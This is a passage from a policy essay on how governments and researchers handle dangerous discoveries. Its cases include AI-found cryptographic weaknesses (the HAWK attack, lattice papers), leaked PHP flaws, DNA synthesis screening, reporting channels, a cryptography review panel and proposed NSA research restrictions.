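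The horsepox team bought its DNA from a commercial supplier, so at least one outsider could have known about the project before the virus existed. The World Health Organization's committee heard about it only afterwards. Screening alone would probably not have changed anything, because the customer was a respected virologist at a public university with a legitimate purpose. The supplier would also have had to report unusual orders from customers it trusted, not just from those it found suspicious. Even with that rule, a supplier would probably have missed the mousepox work, because mousepox does not infect people and there would have been no reason to put it on a screening list.

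*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) showed that AI could redesign known toxins so that screening software sometimes missed them. The team, led by Microsoft researchers, told the software's makers before publishing, and the improved software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. That is a good result for a fix that took little effort, but the remaining 3% may matter more. Screening also can't detect or contain a discovery that consists entirely of software.

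### When the finders report it themselves

In many of the earlier cases, the finders knew before anyone else that something was wrong. Ron Jackson saw that ten mice had died, and Robert Tappan Morris saw that his worm was out of control. If people in their position have someone to tell and little to fear from telling, officials can learn about a surprise without monitoring everyone's computers.

A three-person AI team that finds a dangerous ability in a model it downloaded has no obvious place to report it. By contrast, a person who finds a flaw in a program can tell its maker or a response team such as CERT, and a biologist can tell their institution or funder. California's SB 53 requires the state's emergency services office to accept reports from the public, but it defines the incidents in terms of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's scientific panel can alert the European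 Commission to a smaller general-purpose model, and the team could write to one of the panel's 60 experts, but it may not have heard of them.

The finders also need different protection from the kind that laws usually offer. Whistleblower laws stop employers from punishing employees, which helps staff at a major lab but does little for someone with no employer. Morris feared prosecution. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would no longer charge people who test security in good faith under the law he was convicted of breaking, though he would not have qualified because he released a worm onto other people's machines. *The California Report* recommends similar safe harbours for outsiders who evaluate AI models.

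Frédéric Joliot's colleagues, by contrast, feared losing credit. Gregory Breit's committee addressed that fear in 1940 by promising to print withheld papers with their original dates. A finder can now do something similar without a committee by publishing a short digital fingerprint of a document, which proves the document existed that day without revealing its contents.

Who receives a report matters as much as who makes it. Gerhard Schrader reported tabun, as the law required, and the German army built a factory to produce it. A receiving office would need experts, secure premises and a reputation for fairness. It would not be expensive by government standards, but it would take years to build. The main weakness of relying on reports is that people report only what they recognize as important. Louis Turner did not realize that he had found the easiest route to an atomic bomb, and so he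 nearly published it.

### HAWK

Reporting worked well in the summer of 2026. HAWK was a candidate for a new US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Its designers meant it to resist quantum computers, which could break most of today's signature schemes if anyone builds a large enough one. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

One researcher at Anthropic, who knew theoretical computer science but was no expert in the relevant mathematics, set a group of Claude agents to work on it. The human mostly managed the project. An agent had the decisive idea and dropped it as hopeless, and another picked it up and made it work. The whole process took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected cost of recovering a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸:

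2⁶⁴ ÷ 2³⁸ = 2²⁶ ≈ 67 million times fewer

The versions of HAWK with larger keys were still impractical to attack, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to be as safe as its designers intended, which removed much of the reason for choosing it. Anthropic told the designers in June and published on July 28. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to Ivezic's article on the factoring of RSA-896.

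This was about as easy as a disclosure can be. Everybody knew who was responsible for HAWK, the US standards agency NIST had invited people to attack it, and nobody was using it yet. The researcher also worked for a major lab. But a small team could have matched the budget and expertise.

Checking such claims could become harder than making them. The HAWK attack was easy to confirm because anyone could run it. The attack on weakened AES needs far too much data to run. The model spent a week finding it, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. Anthropic expects human checkers to become the bottleneck. An office that received reports from hundreds of small teams with AI agents would soon face the same bottleneck, and some of the reports would be wrong.

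### The PHP flaws

In October 2026, word of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, got out before the repairs were ready. Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models had found the flaws and reported them privately, according to *PHP rushes out emergency patches* by The Next Web (2026). TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their own sites because they feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before they were fixed.

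PHP's developers released the fixes on October 21. Within five days, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass attacks (*PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026). Although the secret did not last long enough, the damage was limited, partly because some large organizations were willing to switch systems off, which a hospital or a bank can't easily do.

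Private reporting caught these flaws, and it would also have helped with the ones Morris used in 1988. Its drawback is that, for a time, a few people know about a danger while everyone else is exposed to it. If a hint gets out during that time, attackers may learn where to look before most defenders have a patch to install.

### The cryptographic findings of December

In November 2026 rumours spread that an AI model had broken RSA. Martin (2026) reported on December 1, in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, that the rumours were false. Anthropic had been preparing four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind several of the new standards meant to resist quantum computers. It shared the papers with several cryptographers on November 16 and published them on November 30. The embargo did not hold completely for the two weeks. According to Constantin (2026),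 in *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*, an outside cryptographer announced before publication that he had a copy.

In a separate and more serious development, US agencies said on December 2 that several AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that there was no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA told the owners of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to the new standards. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that each had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics. Both had reported the weaknesses to the government and would not publish their methods or the exact dates.

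| Finding | Who heard first | When the public heard | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK attack | HAWK's designers, in June | July 28 | Academics, officials and companies saw advance copies |
| PHP flaws | PHP's developers | October 21, with the repairs | Word leaked, and some sites restricted access |
| Lattice papers | Several cryptographers, on November 16 | November 30 | False rumours about RSA, and an outsider got a copy |
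| Withheld weaknesses | The US government | December 2, in outline only | The companies and officials agreed what to disclose |

Two companies found such weaknesses at about the same time, which is a strong reason to expect that others will and helps explain the warning. But a warning without details is hard to act on. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, objected that the government had named no algorithms, that the experts who knew were sworn to secrecy, and that everyone else had little information. People began trying to infer the details, and one well-known programmer guessed where the weakness lay from the methods the NSA had told operators to remove. Advice to defenders nearly always reveals something to attackers, so officials have to balance keeping a weakness secret against helping people protect themselves.

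Soghoian, an independent security expert, also raised the problem of who receives a report. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it might have already known about these weaknesses and kept quiet, and the public has no way to find out. The US government has a formal process for weighing such secrets against public safety, but Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy and that NIST, not the NSA, should speak for the government on these matters.

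### A panel to judge the claims

When only a few people have seen a finding, someone that both they and the public trust has to say how bad it is. A group of cryptographers set up the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) in late November to do this. Its 21 members come from universities, research institutes and industry, and serve in a personal capacity. They advise on how to disclose a break, tell the people it affects, and prepare for the next one.

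The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) appeared on the same day as the lattice papers. It concluded that the new attack would take vastly more computation than known attacks, which were already impractically slow, and that organizations should keep adopting the new standards. This helped to distinguish a real result from the rumours about RSA. The panel also urged AI companies to share what they had tried without success. This would be valuable because few people publish their failures, and a system's resistance to a determined attack is evidence that it is safe.

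A panel like this could have helped the mousepox team, which had to find its own advisers. It might have been less help to Ralph Merkle, because the leading cryptographers of 1975 thought his idea was pointless. The panel costs little because its members are volunteers, but 21 people could not handle a steady stream of difficult claims. The members used AI models to help estimate the resources the lattice attack would need.

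Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, noted that CIRG had not explained how it chooses cases or whether it has any formal authority. Stephen Weis, who factored RSA-896 and works for Anthropic, announced the group on social media and then stressed that it was independent. Nothing suggests otherwise, but its members can assess only what a company decides to show them. The group has publicly assessed the lattice papers but has published nothing on the weaknesses that the companies are withholding, which are the ones people most want assessed.

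### Restricting the research

Governments could also try to stop the research that leads to dangerous surprises, or decide who may do it. On December 6, Reuters' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed sources, that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on breaking cryptography at the NSA's request. The agency was considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and to see any important finding first. It might also limit how commercial customers could use AI in this field.

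A first look would certainly have caught the HAWK attack. In the 1970s, it would also have caught public-key cryptography. The NSA would have liked to keep public-key cryptography secret, though its director at the time later changed his mind.

According to one source, Anthropic has already lost nearly two months of work to the present pause, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Some foreign cryptographers could be forbidden to read their own research. Sam Altman of OpenAI accepted that the government should decide such questions for encryption. Soghoian told Reuters that there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math", and Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reported that industry and independent experts argued the controls would harm national security. The voluntary reviews of the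 early 1980s worked for a while because there were only a few dozen researchers. Three companies are even easier to contact, but a small team with an open-weight model would not be contacted, and Reuters could not establish whether the proposed rules would apply to such a team.

Barnett's case for restrictions is broader, since he wants to stop better training methods from undermining compute thresholds. He thinks governments will probably need such limits to hold AI development back for more than a few months, but hopes they could be narrow enough to leave most useful work alone. Magic's work on cheaper training and a new brain-like method of the kind Steven Byrnes expects would both be obvious targets.

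Barnett suggests that officials could track researchers and regularly interview them about their work. This might be feasible because the number of people who can advance the most capable AI is still fairly small, and a government that recruited many of them for a secret project would risk being noticed. But researchers can move to a country that doesn't cooperate, and no state will readily let foreign inspectors into its classified laboratories. Tracking people will also achieve much less if AI agents can do the research.

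Interviews are also a heavy burden on a free society, and they would do little to prevent accidents. If asked in 1997, Jackson would have truthfully said that he was working on contraception for mice. Openness has practical value too, since outsiders are often the people most likely to find and repair a flaw. HAWK might have become a standard if nobody had been free to attack it.

### Buying time and being ready

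Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that governments can't keep a capability from spreading for long but can use the time before it spreads, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". The buffer begins when one of the most advanced models first shows a new ability and ends when almost anyone can get it. In that time, people can repair software, stock medicines or change how they check identities.

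Before the cryptographic findings, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years to move their systems to the new standards. They now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, which gives them up to 207 days from the date of their statement. If competitors are 90 days behind, someone else could find the same weaknesses before the work is finished. The comparison is rough, because someone would still have to point a similar model at the right problem, which might have happened already or might take years. Most organizations will also need longer than these two companies, which know exactly what is wrong.

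Toner's plan assumes that work at the frontier will give warning of new abilities. This is reasonable for abilities that need the largest models, provided the lab notices them and tells somebody. When a small team finds something first, on hardware that many people own, there may be no buffer. The women in the first deepfakes had none, because by the time a journalist explained what was happening, anyone with a gaming computer and some skill could make one.

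Resilience helps no matter who makes the discovery. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), call it the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on what the models can do, which would leave society some time to adjust. But defenders usually work in larger and slower organizations than attackers do. Governments and companies had been planning the move to quantum-resistant cryptography for years and were still far from done when the warning came.

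Some preparation is useful against many different surprises. CIRG recommends that engineers build systems in which they can quickly replace one cryptographic method with another, so that it matters less which one fails. The mousepox result led to work on smallpox drugs that would help whether a new strain came from a laboratory accident, a terrorist or nature. The sites that restricted access during the PHP scare could do so because somebody was able to decide quickly.

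The difficulty is paying for it, because the money has to come from thousands of organizations, each of which gains little until something goes wrong. Haste is also risky. Soghoian worries that a panicked change of cryptography will take down important systems, and cites the network fault that had recently grounded flights across the United States. Some kinds of damage also can't be repaired afterwards. People can replace a broken cipher in months if they must, but a new vaccine has to be developed, tested, manufactured and given to people one by one. This makes early detection especially valuable in biology. SecureBio, an American non-profit, sequences whatever genetic material is present in sewage instead of testing only for known diseases. This could detect a virus that nobody had thought to look for, but only after it had begun to infect people.
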